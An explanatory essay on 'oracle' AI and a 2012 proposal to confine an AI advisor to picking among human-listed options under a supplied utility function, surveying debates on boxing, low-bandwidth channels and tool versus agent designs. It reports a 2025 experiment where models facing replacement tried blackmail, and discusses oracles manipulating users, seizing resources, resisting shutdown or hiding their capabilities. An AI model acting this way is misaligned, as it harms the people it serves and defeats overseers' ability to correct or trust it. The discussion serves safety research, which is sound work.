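# Restricting a powerful AI advisor to bounded questions about a fixed utility function

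## The proposal and the ideas behind it

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), an oracle is an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. The idea appeals to people who worry about very capable AI, because a machine that only answers questions seems easier to control than one that acts. The most useful question to ask an oracle is probably "what should we do?", but some alignment theorists hold that an AI able to answer that well would be as hard to build safely as one that fully shares human values. In March 2012 a commenter on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, suggested that the person asking instead list three options and state a goal exactly, and that the AI only pick the option that served the goal best.

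The comment is a few sentences long, and its author could assume readers knew what alignment, utility functions and oracles were, but a newcomer needs all three terms explained.

Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people actually want. Part of the difficulty is specifying what people want. Nobody has written a complete account of human values, and a request that leaves something out can go wrong when a capable system follows it literally. For example, a system asked to rid a patient of cancer could do so by killing every cell in the patient's body. The rest of the difficulty is engineering a system that pursues the specified goal and no other. In 2012, people on LessWrong usually spoke of "Friendly AI", meaning a powerful AI that shares human values, and they called a problem "FAI-complete" if it was as hard as building one.

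### Scoring outcomes

A utility function is one way to state a goal exactly. It gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Since nobody knows for certain what a choice will lead to, these numbers have to be combined with probabilities. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

Suppose a town council can build a flood wall, dredge the river or do nothing, and a serious flood either comes in the next ten years or doesn't. The council scores the six possible outcomes from 0 to 100. Doing nothing scores 100 if no flood comes, since the town keeps both its money and its houses, and 0 if one does. The wall scores 80 without a flood and 70 with one, so if the chance of a flood is 30%, the wall's expected utility is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 = 77.

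| Option | Utility if no flood comes | Utility if a flood comes | Expected utility at 30% risk | Expected utility at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a wall | 80 | 70 | 77 | 79 |
| Dredge the river | 90 | 40 | 75 | 85 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 70 | 90 |

The wall is the best choice at a 30% risk of flooding, but at 10% the best choice is to do nothing, even though the council's scores are the same. The answer therefore depends on both what the council cares about, which the scores express, and how the river behaves, which a good forecaster may know far better than the council does. The 2012 proposal therefore has people supply the scores and the AI supply the forecasts and the arithmetic. The calculation leaves out whatever the scores omit. If the wall would push floodwater onto a village downstream, and the council forgot to count the village, the calculation would still give the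 wall a 77.

### AIs that act and AIs that answer

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted powerful AIs into what he called castes. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, part of a reading guide to the book, lists them as oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. A sovereign acts on its own over long periods to pursue a broad aim. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry on a site that explained alignment ideas, calls a genie "task-directed" and describes it as an AI that pursues a series of limited goals set by its user.

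A sovereign aiming to protect the town might hire contractors, buy up land and press for a dam upstream, and continue for decades without consulting anyone again. A genie ordered to build a wall would build it and stop. An oracle would estimate the flood risk for the council, which would have to do everything else.

Arbital reasonably classes oracles as a kind of genie, since answering a question is itself a limited task. An oracle can therefore be a system with the goal of answering. Many writers also assume that the oracle sits in a "box", cut off from networks and machinery so that it can affect the outside world only through its answers.

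### Where the oracle idea came from

Bostrom's connection with oracles is older than his book. LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits him with first suggesting the name, and EA Forum's *Oracle AI* describes him as "apparently" the first to have the idea. In December 2005, Michael Wilson wrote on a mailing list about advanced AI that an oracle was Bostrom's preferred option. Bostrom (2005) replied in *Re: Passive AI* that "preferred" might be too strong and that he had no settled opinion.

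The proposal attracted Bostrom because its goal was modest, and he expected that to make it easier to specify than the goal of a rival plan from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's plan would have had an AI remake the world according to humanity's "extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Bostrom's example of a modest goal was to find the most accurate answer possible in five seconds, using only certain circuits and sources of information, and to print it on ten pages. Before launching an AI that might transform the world, people could then learn what would happen if they did various things. They could also ask for a cancer drug, or for advice on how to build more ambitious AI.

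Bostrom thought this would require finding safe rules to prevent crude failures, such as an oracle that turns the universe into computing hardware to answer better. Access would also need limits, because whoever could question the oracle would hold a great deal of power. But he thought a wise asker could use early questions to make later steps safer, and that users might agree more readily to ask a few wise questions than to build a Friendly AI.

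Wilson thought an oracle looked much easier to build than a Friendly AI but was still "tremendously dangerous". He argued that if people ask it for a plan of action, they let it reshape reality through them as far as it can. This objection is directly relevant to the 2012 comment, in which people write the plans and the AI only chooses among them.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) treated the subject at greater length in *Thinking inside the box*, published in the journal *Minds and Machines*. They analysed and criticised various methods of controlling an oracle, and concluded that this limited form of AI might be safer than unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. One danger is that an oracle could exploit the psychological weaknesses of the people talking to it. Speed alone might make it good at this. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an AI that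 reasons a thousand times faster than a person would have considerably better social skills just from having the time to think each reply through.

An oracle might be safer mostly because a person decides whether to act on its answers. Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, describes and then argues against the hope that AIs confined to informational work, with humans approving and carrying out every action, could give equally good results without the risk. Byrnes (2019), in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, made an argument from coordination, that if everyone stopped at oracles, a high technological barrier would separate people from the most dangerous systems, which operate freely with no human in the loop. Byrnes has since said that the post no longer reflects his thinking.

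### The comment of March 2012

Muehlhauser (2012), in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs*, was much less hopeful about the approach. Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, a Friendly AI research organisation, at the time. Working from an old draft by Daniel Dewey, he divided oracles into AIs whose goal is to answer questions and systems with no goals at all, which he likened to very smart calculators. He classed the "Advisor", which takes in data about the world and somehow works out what we ought to do, as one of the calculators. He judged advisors FAI-complete (as hard as building Friendly AI), partly because working out what we "ought" to do involves all of human values.

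The commenter replied to that entry that there might be ways around the difficulty if people asked "somewhat less generic questions", such as which of three options would be best "if I want to satisfy this utility function". A general advisor answering the open question has to think up possible courses of action, decide what counts as good, and predict where each course would lead. Here the asker supplies the options and the utility function, so the advisor only has to predict the outcomes and compare them.

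The comment's next sentence, that "this" is the best one found so far, is less clear. Read literally, "this" is the utility function, so the asker would work with a provisional statement of goals and replace it on finding a better one. The phrase also suggests a more mechanical procedure, in which the asker includes the best option found so far, the incumbent, in the next question alongside new options. After the wall came out ahead of dredging and doing nothing, the council would ask the advisor to compare it with a higher wall and a plan to let the meadows upstream flood. If the meadow plan came out ahead, it would be the incumbent in the question after that.

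An asker can work on both goals and plans, but a restricted question helps only with the plans, because the AI takes the utility function as given. The procedure with an incumbent better explains why anyone would want to ask a series of these questions. A single question can at most identify the best of three ideas that people already had, while a series lets them keep their best idea as they look for a better one.

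The commenter put a good deal of weight on the order of the questions, saying that with a "smart ordering" people could probably get a lot done "quite safely". The commenter did not explain what makes an ordering smart. One possibility, suggested by Bostrom's remark about wise askers, is to begin with questions whose answers make the later ones less risky. Another is to begin with questions whose answers people can check, and move on to harder ones only after the AI has a track record. Either might work, but the commenter gave no reason to think the process would be safe, and it is probably fairest to treat the idea as a suggestion that somebody still has to turn into a design.

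The proposal comes with two caveats. The first is that people probably can't keep asking questions like this indefinitely. The commenter gave no reason, but one plausible worry is that the options people write down next week depend on what the AI picked this week, so a long run of answers could lead to an outcome that nobody would have agreed to in one step.

The other caveat is that somebody must first build the advisor safely. The comment ends with the question of how to create a powerful AI without recursive self-improvement, or one that has no goals. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves its own design, which makes it more capable and so better at improving its design again. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that this could lead to an "intelligence explosion". Builders may have little idea what kind of AI the process has produced.

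A goal can cause problems even when it sounds harmless. LessWrong summarises an informal argument by Yudkowsky that every oracle will have something like a goal, because few of the many possible beliefs are correct, and any method that picks out the correct ones is already aimed at an outcome. An oracle might conclude that it could answer more accurately with more computing power, which it could get by converting all the matter outside its box into computers. The argument is contentious, and it concerns the goals an oracle would have more than what it could do from inside a box. Still, restricting the questions people ask doesn't rule out such a goal, because it doesn't restrict how they build the machine.

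The comment leaves two important questions open. The first is how much of the alignment problem is removed by giving the AI a utility function, and how much is passed to the asker. The AI no longer has to work out human values, but somebody still has to write the function. The second is how much influence the AI keeps. A single answer can only select an option that people have already listed, but a long series of answers gives the AI many chances to push in the same direction.

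The council would also often be unable to spot a false answer, because it would be consulting the AI for forecasts better than its own. Even true answers might not be useful enough to justify the effort. Branwen argues that AIs limited to informing people will be less intelligent and less economically valuable than AIs that act. Arbital gives the extreme case of a system that could safely report that a theorem has a proof in set theory, but that nobody can see how to use to save the world. A restricted advisor could be useful on many more subjects than that, but it would still depend on people to come up with options worth comparing.

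## Why a general advisor is said to be as hard as full alignment

The March 2012 commenter was trying to get around the claim that a general advisor is FAI-complete, meaning as hard as full alignment. According to LessWrong's *Fai-Complete*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) argues the same about any safe design for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The entry lists oracles, "tool" AIs that only calculate, and a "nanny" AI that would only stop anyone from building a more advanced AI until safer designs exist.

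Computer scientists usually support a claim like this with a reduction, which shows that one problem is at least as hard as another because anyone who had solved the first could easily solve the second. For instance, multiplying is at least as hard as squaring, because anyone who can multiply any two numbers can square a number by multiplying it by itself. To show that a general advisor is as hard as Friendly AI, someone has to explain how to turn a working advisor into a Friendly AI.

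### An oracle that could write the code

Yudkowsky offered such a reduction in his 2008 essay "Dreams of Friendliness", which LessWrong cites for the argument. If an oracle accepts any question in English, somebody can ask it for the code of an AI that always does the right thing. If the oracle can answer, that person has a Friendly AI, so building the oracle must be at least as hard as building a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky added that an oracle that could work out which questions people should ask would hardly need people to ask them.

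The reduction seems sound, but it only relates the difficulty of building a safe oracle to that of building Friendly AI. It doesn't establish how hard either is. If a safe oracle were easy, Friendly AI would be easy too, because people could build the oracle and ask it for the code. Bostrom had hoped for something similar when he suggested asking an oracle how to build more ambitious AI. Stuart Armstrong took the same view in the discussion under his post *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI*. He thought this route more plausible than a direct attempt at Friendly AI, partly because people are much better at correcting errors than at preventing them. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) describes a more recent plan of the same type, in which developers build an AI that is expert at AI research and have it solve alignment, in the hope that research is a narrower task and so easier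 to make safe. The essay argues that the plan won't solve the problem.

So the pessimistic reading needs a separate reason to think that the oracle itself would be hard to build safely. Yudkowsky's reason was that good answers take a lot of work, most of it invisible. When somebody asks the time and hears "half past seven", neither person notices a goal being pursued, but the answer depended on a brain shaped by evolution, a watch designed by engineers and the skill of turning one's head, learned as a baby. An oracle would similarly have to decide what evidence to gather, how to interpret it, which of countless possible replies is correct, and perhaps how to rewrite its own code to think better. Yudkowsky called this work optimisation. He argued that an optimiser much more powerful than people is dangerous if it doesn't share their values, even if its only goal is to answer questions.

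A reader called Shane objected that an oracle could be far more passive. His machine would take in data, update an enormous probability distribution and halt, and people would then look up the chance of one event given another. He compared it to GZIP, a file compression program, since predicting data and compressing it are closely related. Yudkowsky replied that a program searching freely for better ways to compress might find one that contained a self-improving AI. Shane answered that his machine would use a much more limited method, and accepted that it might not be a true oracle in Yudkowsky's sense. When Yudkowsky asked whether it could infer Newton's laws, Shane guessed that the simplest version could not, but he thought such a machine could still predict financial markets very well.

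The premise about optimisation therefore looks fairly strong for an AI that has to make discoveries and much weaker for one that applies known methods to a lot of data. A restricted advisor could be either. Forecasting a river mostly requires existing hydrology, but comparing three untried treatments for a disease may require new science.

Yudkowsky claimed that getting an oracle to answer questions as its programmers meant them, and otherwise to leave the world alone, was a large Friendly AI problem in itself, though he did not claim that nobody could build one. He also said that about once a year he asked himself how much safety people would gain by making their first Friendly AI an oracle. One reader suggested that a bug that would be catastrophic in an AI free to act might be survivable in an oracle, which could even point the bug out. If so, an oracle could be as hard to build correctly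 as an AI free to act and still be less dangerous when its builders make a mistake.

### What an advisor would need to know

Muehlhauser based his verdict about advisors on two things that building one would require. First, the builders would have to turn "what ought we to do?" into something a machine can compute, which he thought required either a complete formal statement of human values or a formal method for finding one. Second, answering the question would require a full theory of how to choose means to an end, known as instrumental decision-making.

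Both requirements look too strong if they are meant to cover all advice. A doctor can advise a patient well without a complete statement of the patient's values, and a general can plan a campaign without a full theory of decisions. But the doctor already shares most of the patient's values, and the doctor and patient would probably both notice if the advice went badly wrong. Muehlhauser's premises are more plausible for an advisor that doesn't start out sharing its users' values and is so much more capable than they are that they follow advice they can't check.

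Muehlhauser argued that using an oracle only for factual questions, and never asking it what to do, doesn't avoid the problem. If a question-answerer, as he called such a system, can say what people ought to do, it is an advisor and therefore FAI-complete. If it can't, many of its answers will be "radically unsafe", because it doesn't understand the values that make one course of action safe and another disastrous.

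A commenter replied that the second case sounded like daily life. People use tools to answer some of their questions and then decide for themselves what is safe, and a system with no goals would have no reason to persuade them that something dangerous was safe. Somebody brought up the cancer cure that kills every cell, and the reply was that governments test new drugs and such a cure would fail the tests. An unfriendly AI with its own aims might design something to pass the tests, but an AI that only answered questions seemed about as likely to cause a disaster that way as a well-intentioned but not completely competent person.

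The comparison with a well-intentioned person is doubtful. A person designing a drug doesn't want to kill patients, so they will abandon a design that looks lethal whether or not a test would catch it. A program that searches far more designs for the one that best fits the question as worded lacks that safeguard. Testing also works only where people can run a trial, and a council can't test a flood wall on another town first.

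A restricted advisor falls under the second half of Muehlhauser's dilemma because it can't say what anybody ought to do. But the danger in that half comes mostly from plans the AI devises, and a restricted advisor doesn't devise any. It can rank a disastrous plan first only if the asker listed that plan. The asker may still list a plan without seeing its dangers, which is a real risk but much smaller than the risk from an open search through every possible plan.

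### Whether an oracle's goal must contain human values

Muehlhauser also argued that if an oracle does have a goal, such as answering questions, its builders would have to forbid it from seizing resources for its calculations, resisting being switched off, threatening people, tricking them into asking easier questions, or hypnotising them into reporting satisfaction. He thought the list of prohibitions was virtually endless, and concluded that even a question-answering goal would have to include a full specification of human values.

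One commenter objected that nobody had established that a general advisor is as hard as full alignment, and offered the deliberately silly counterexample of an AI motivated to go wild if it is outside its box, and otherwise to stay inside and be friendly. That motive is safe in a boxed oracle but unsafe in an AI at large, so the two safety problems can't be exactly the same. The example doesn't show that an oracle can do without human values, because the motive includes being friendly. The commenter's broader point was that nobody had ruled out that some combination of physical limits and simpler motives would make an oracle behave well.

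Armstrong gave a better example, in which Hitler and Gandhi each say what they want from a superintelligence. They would disagree about almost everything if the AI were free to act, but they could both tell an oracle to stay inside the box and answer questions accurately. If people with such opposed values can agree on the goal, it can hardly need to include the values they disagree about.

A reader pointed out that Hitler and Gandhi could also agree on "obey my commands". Armstrong answered that this would define a genie, and that a safe genie would have to understand the intentions behind commands and extend them to unusual cases. He thought that a safe genie would have to be friendly and a safe oracle would not, but he called this a judgement call and conceded that "accurately" was also hard to define. His example shows that an oracle's goal can leave out a large part of human values.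 The values it still needs are mostly those the two men might have shared, such as not wanting a machine to hypnotise them.

A second commenter in the 2012 thread disputed the claim that a limited channel is no defence against a superintelligence. They argued that the limit might well be enough if an oracle can output only a few bits (a bit is one yes or no) and can't convey anything by the timing of its reply. The commenter still agreed with Muehlhauser's caution, but thought there were better reasons for it: nobody knows how narrow the channel has to be, the AI might pretend to be less capable than it is, and its operators might widen the channel to make it more useful. The last risk matters for the restricted question because, although a single choice among three options carries less than two bits, people who find the answers useful will want to ask more questions.

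### Karnofsky's tool AI

The people in these debates mostly described their oracles in ordinary English. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more specific. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, discussed the Singularity Institute's work (Jaan Tallinn is a co-founder of Skype), and in their dialogue Karnofsky wrote out a general advisor as a short program. He pictured something like Google Maps with much wider abilities. In words, the program does the following:

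1. It constructs a utility function from the user's request.
2. It takes each possible action in turn and predicts the outcome.
3. It scores that outcome, and if the score beats the best so far, it stores the action as the new leader.
4. When it has gone through every action, it reports the leader to the user, with an explanation.

Karnofsky developed the distinction between tools and agents in a critique of the institute. Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* quotes him as saying that both kinds of AI calculate which action would maximise some quantity. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while an agent carries out the action.

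The "leader" in the third step has the same role as the incumbent in a series of restricted questions, but Karnofsky's program makes all the comparisons internally and considers every possible action.

Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky in 2012 that the program had four "magical" components, meaning that nobody had said how they would work. The AI has to grasp the user's utility function, model the world well enough to predict the results of actions, find a good plan without checking every possible plan, and explain that plan to the user.

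The general advisor needs human values for the first component. A restricted question removes most, but not all, of this need. If the council's function gives points for each house that stays dry, the AI still has to identify houses in its own model of the world and determine what counts as dry.

The restriction also removes most of the planning, because an AI given a list of three options can check all three. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Such programs take shortcuts, and some of the faster ones guarantee only that the chosen route is no longer than a known multiple of the best route's length. For harder problems, the plan depends on the shortcuts as well as on the utility function, so a user who approved of the function might still be surprised by the plan.

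The world model stays, and it is probably the component Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about most. Karnofsky couldn't see why prediction should be the dangerous part. He thought the prediction function could copy the human one, with better hardware and fewer distractions, without needing to improve itself or maximise anything. Yudkowsky answered with the example of Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and 15 more to find a computer method that solves every position in 20 or fewer. No unaided brain could have done this, however fast. People did it by studying the structure of the problem and inventing a better method, and an AI would need to be able to invent methods too if it were to outdo humanity.

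An AI that copied human prediction methods, as Karnofsky suggests, could still help a council a good deal, because it would forecast with ordinary human ability and never tire. Yudkowsky's reply applies when people want answers that human methods couldn't reach. The same choice between modest and inventive forecasts arises with a restricted advisor, even if the list of options is shortened.

Yudkowsky gave two examples to show that the fourth component, explanation, is harder than it sounds. If somebody asks a chess computer why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an oracle gives a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people can't verify for themselves that the protein will even fold into the predicted shape. Telling the AI to make its plans understandable would give it a new goal, which it might achieve by changing what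 people believe.

Armstrong thought that writing a good summary was nearly the whole problem. A superintelligence's plan would consist of steps such as running a certain program, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, and no reader could tell where they led. People would have to rely on the AI's summary, so somebody would have to define what makes a summary good. If a good summary were one that people in the future would agree was good, the AI could propose to lobotomise everybody and describe the plan as a cure. Comparing sample summaries wouldn't solve this either, because people wouldn't know what the samples summarised.

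He also noticed that a tool's plans have to work when people carry them out. A plan that began by killing named individuals one after another would fail, because people would see the pattern and stop. The AI would therefore favour plans that nobody would want to stop until it was too late. Some readers replied that a tool might only report which plans would score highest, without choosing its report to influence the reader. Such a tool would have no motive to deceive, but its best plan could still be one that nobody understood.

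A restricted question avoids most of this, because people wrote the options and presumably understand them. The AI only has to name one, not summarise it. The asker doesn't learn why the AI chose that option, but doesn't need the AI to explain what the option is. This advantage depends on people writing the options. If the council asks a second AI to draft its flood plans, it again has plans it can't understand.

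### A yes/no box that becomes an agent

Restricting an AI to yes/no answers may not make it much easier to control. Christiano's *Safe AI from question-answering* describes how to build an autonomous agent from such an AI. The agent chooses between two actions at a time. Before each choice, it asks the AI which action the user would think best after considering the situation at great length, then takes the one the AI rates as more probable. A string of yes/no decisions can encode any message or plan, so the limit on each answer doesn't limit what the agent can eventually do.

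Christiano assumes only that the box can estimate the probability that a mathematical statement is true, and that it never does predictably worse than some reference human. It doesn't have to understand English. The programmers have to define the user mathematically, by giving examples of the user's responses and a rule for learning a model from them. They also have to define an imaginary setting in which the user can think for as long as necessary, perhaps by simulating a whole civilisation. This process is never run, and serves only to give the question a precise meaning so that the box can estimate how the process would turn out.

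Christiano then proves that this agent, A, makes the best possible use of its box if the imagined deliberation captures the user's values. His theorem is that if another AI, B, would produce better results than A by the user's considered judgement, then B must also be better at answering questions, in the sense that people could use B to generate a set of questions on which B is right more often than A.

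To make the proof work, he assumes that the imagined user gives each outcome a utility from 0 to 1 and then picks between the two actions at random, with odds that depend on the utilities. If one action's outcome is worth 0.2 more than the other's, the user picks that action with a probability 0.2 higher, so 60% against 40%. An AI's answer counts as right if it matches the user's pick.

For example, suppose an AI has to make two decisions about a town's flood defences, first whether to buy some meadows upstream and then whether to breach the river bank so that they can flood. Left to itself, A doesn't buy the meadows, and the result is worth 0.5. If the town owned the meadows, A would leave the bank alone, wasting the money, and the result would be worth 0.4. B buys the meadows and breaches the bank, and the result is worth 0.8.

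| Question met while running B | Result with A's answer | Result with B's answer, then A in charge | Chance A is right | Chance B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the meadows? | 0.5 | 0.4 | 55% | 45% |
| Breach the bank? | 0.4 | 0.8 | 30% | 70% |

B does worse than A by 0.1 on the first question, because the user judges the purchase assuming that A will make the next decision and waste the meadows. B does better by 0.4 on the second question. B's total advantage is therefore 0.3, which equals the difference between B's final result of 0.8 and A's 0.5. Someone who picked one of the two questions at random would find B right 57.5% of the time and A right 42.5%.

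The sum works out this way for any number of decisions. Each step compares following B through that decision and A afterwards with switching to A one decision earlier. The 0.4 in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels and only the first and last values remain, which makes this a telescoping sum. If B ends up ahead, the sum is positive, so B must have the better average on the individual questions.

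The theorem doesn't show that the agent is safe. Christiano says people can't test whether their definition of deliberation is sensible, because they can't run it. The imagined user would also have experiences quite unlike ordinary life, and might decide it was in a simulation and start behaving erratically. Nobody can produce the correct answers to train on, so the box would have to carry over what it had learned from other questions. He thought that if the scheme failed, it would probably just not work, and that it was more likely to succeed than to fail harmfully.

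The construction is a problem for the restricted question because each of the agent's questions already has almost the same form, in which the box is given two options and a utility function and picks the option that does better. But the agent's utility function is defined as whatever the user would conclude after enormously long thought, which brings back the whole question of what people ought to do. So a short list and a short answer can't by themselves make the problem easier than Friendly AI. If the restriction helps, it must be because the asker writes a function that doesn't refer the AI to some ideal judge, and because people decide what to do with each answer.

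### Advice from language models

People now routinely ask chatbots for advice about their jobs, health and families, and they often get sensible answers. Nobody gave those chatbots a complete formal statement of human values. Training on a huge amount of human writing, and then on people's judgements, seems to have been enough for ordinary advice. That training isn't the formal method for finding values that Muehlhauser had in mind.

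In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, should change the minds of people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. As he read their earlier writing, they had seen specifying a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as people do as a major difficulty. GPT-4 came close to being such a function, because developers could describe an outcome to it and get a reasonable verdict. Barnett thought they had expected a usable specification to be much harder to get than it turned out to be. He wasn't claiming they had expected a superintelligence to fail to understand people.

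Yudkowsky replied that the institute had always meant the problem of getting values into an AI's preferences, which was different from getting them into its predictions. An AI might know exactly what people want and still pursue another aim. A commenter on Armstrong's post had asked why an AI able to guess what people mean by friendliness couldn't simply be left to act on it, and got much the same answer as Yudkowsky's, that the AI wouldn't care.

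Experiments have since shown that a model can know a norm and still violate it. In 2025 Anthropic published a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in which models from several companies handled email at a fictional firm. In one scenario the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical before going ahead with it. The researchers had built the scenario to leave few other options, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, but the result does support Yudkowsky's distinction.

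But the distinction matters less for an advisor than for an agent. An AI that understands human values and honestly reports what they imply is already giving good advice, whatever it would do if it were free to act. The hard part may be getting it to say what it knows. Language models have refuted the premise that advice requires formalised values, at least for advice that people can check against their own judgement. It is still unclear whether the same informal grasp of values would be reliable enough for advice on matters that people can't judge for themselves, which was the case that worried Muehlhauser.

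Progress of this kind is useful for a restricted advisor but not essential. A council could ask a language model whether its scores left anything out, and the model might well mention the village downstream. But that is an open-ended question about what matters, so a council that relies on the reply is no longer asking only restricted questions.

### Which premises the restriction escapes

The premise that the AI must have a full account of human values does not apply to the restricted question, as long as the asker writes out the utility function. A reader of Armstrong's post objected that oracles in general just move the difficulty to the person asking, because phrasing a question so that the answer is what you want seems as hard as getting an AI to do what you want. That is partly true here, but the asker's task is smaller than that of a general advisor's builders. If an AI will search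 every possible action for the highest score, the function has to be close to complete, since the search may find whatever the function left out. To rank three options, the function only has to cover the ways in which those three differ. The council that left the village out of its function will still get the right ranking if none of its three options affects the village.

The restriction similarly reduces the need for a full theory of instrumental decisions, since the AI compares plans and doesn't have to invent them. The premise about optimisation still holds almost entirely, because good forecasts about three options may take as much ingenuity as good forecasts about anything else, and the builders still have to get that ingenuity from a machine they can trust. In the same discussion, Armstrong suggested that people might end up with a limited oracle that could answer only easier questions,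 "or only fully specified ones", which is close to a restricted advisor. A critic replied that such a system might pose no direct risk, but would be a huge step towards general AI if it could make progress beyond what people can manage alone.

Yudkowsky's reduction fails for any single restricted question. To get the code of a Friendly AI from one answer, the asker would have to include it in a list of three programs, and anyone who could do that would already have nearly finished the work. A long series of questions is harder to rule out, because the answers could give a program piece by piece. The asker would need a utility function that made the right piece the best answer to each question, and writing that function might be as hard as writing the program.

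## What exactly the restricted question asks

The 2012 comment stated the restricted question in one line. Whether it is easier to answer safely than "what should we do?" depends on details the line leaves out. In an invented example, a health agency can afford one of three malaria programmes in a region: bed nets, indoor insecticide spraying, or seasonal preventive medicine for young children. The agency lists the programmes, supplies a utility function that counts deaths averted over five years, and asks an AI which programme scores highest.

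### The definition

Call the options a₁ to aₙ and the utility function u. The answer is the option with the highest expected utility if the asker carries it out, which means the aᵢ with the largest value of

Σ P(ω | do(aᵢ)) × u(ω)

Here ω (omega) is a possible outcome, and P(ω | do(aᵢ)) is its probability if the agency funds programme aᵢ. Σ means adding up over all outcomes, as in the flood-wall calculation.

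Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study how to pay an expert for advice, and they define a truthful recommendation in almost the same way. The definition uses the asker's utility function and the expert's probabilities, so a truthful answer can still be mistaken. If the AI overestimates how many families will sleep under the nets, it may truthfully recommend nets when the medicine would save more people. If two options tie, the AI can pick either unless the asker sets a rule, such as choosing whichever tied option comes first on the list.

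"Deaths averted" also needs a definition, because nobody can observe a death that didn't happen. It means the number of people who would have died if the agency had funded nothing, minus the number who die under the programme it funds. The first number is the same for all three programmes, so the programme that averts the most deaths is the one under which the fewest people die.

### Effect and correlation

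The formula uses "do" because people often confuse what follows an action with what the action causes. Dynomight's blog post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D might reduce the risk of death a little.

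The health agency could make a similar mistake with records from other regions. Suppose earlier funders mostly chose spraying where governments were already opening clinics, and mostly chose the medicine where health services were collapsing:

| Programme | Fall in deaths where funders chose it | Fall that would have happened anyway | Deaths averted by the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor spraying | 4,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
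| Bed nets | 3,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Seasonal medicine | 2,000 | −1,000 (a rise) | 3,000 |

The restricted question is about the last column of figures. An AI that used the first column instead would recommend spraying, the worst of the three options.

A decision can also be a clue to facts the forecaster doesn't have. Dynomight imagines people betting on Tesla's share price if the chair of its board fires Elon Musk. They might think a new chief executive would do slightly better and still bet on a lower price, because the firing would suggest that the chair hates Musk and may damage the company to hurt him. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes a case in which Kim Jong-un's hold on power affects both whether Hillary Clinton wins an election and whether the US suffers a nuclear attack. Bettors would then associate her victory with an attack it didn't cause.

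Dynomight argues that the agency can't avoid this just by promising to follow the AI's answer when the forecasters are bettors in a market, even though its own private information would no longer affect the choice. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers flip whichever coin attracts the higher price and refund bets on the other. A bettor should pay more for B, even though A is more likely to land heads, because if other people discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and the bettor will get a refund.

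The agency would have a version of this problem if it planned to test local mosquitoes and drop the spraying if they were resistant. The deaths averted when spraying went ahead would then include only cases where the mosquitoes weren't resistant. The agency should say whether the option is "spray" or "test first, and spray only if the insecticide works", because the two plans have different expected utilities.

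The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed governing by such markets, points out in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that forecasts conditional on a random decision avoid the difficulty, because a lottery's result reveals nothing about the agency or the region. Without holding a lottery, the agency can ask the AI how many people would die if a lottery had picked each programme. This wording is a good plain-English version of "do".

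### Four restrictions

The proposal restricts the form of the answer, the source of the values, the source of the options and the order of the questions. A system can have some of these restrictions without the others, and they guard against different things.

The AI's reply is limited to naming an option so that it can't use the reply to persuade or deceive the reader. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe a "low-bandwidth oracle" that must choose its answer from a list that its operators have good reason to think contains nothing dangerous.

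The asker supplies the utility function so that the AI doesn't decide what counts as good. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't insist on this. They suggest that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could deduce what its users want, which would let people use it for goals like "We'll know it when we see it". Its answers would be just as short, but it would need to understand its users much better.

In a discussion under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much safety comes from making people state their goals. Christiano compared an AI that asks people for each short-term objective with one that predicts what they would say. He thought asking added relatively little safety and had a major drawback, since the AI's errors about people would mostly be harmless. Yudkowsky thought that predicting people well enough was probably a lot harder than getting an AI to carry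 out a limited order cautiously. If Yudkowsky is right, the asker has a much stronger reason to write the utility function personally.

The asker writes the options so that the AI can't devise a plan that scores well in a way nobody wanted. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong imagines an AI that has to "prevent human suffering", and one of its two plans is to kill everyone. Killing everyone would also end deaths from malaria, but the health agency would never put that on its list.

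Finally, the asker controls the order of the questions, because answers that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn of this risk and recommend breaking a problem into parts whose answers people can verify before going on. The agency might ask about a single district and wait for the results before asking about the whole region.

An example from Karnofsky and Tallinn shows that a bounded answer and a stated goal do little to make an oracle safe without the other restrictions. Tallinn imagined a simple "master" program that repeatedly asks an oracle which packets of data to send to the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. The goal comes from outside the oracle, and each answer is only a choice of packet. But the options include anything a computer could send, and no person reviews an answer before the program asks for the next. Christiano's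 agent built from yes/no questions also runs without human review between answers. Karnofsky agreed that an oracle this capable would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about people using it to seize power than about people connecting it to such a program.

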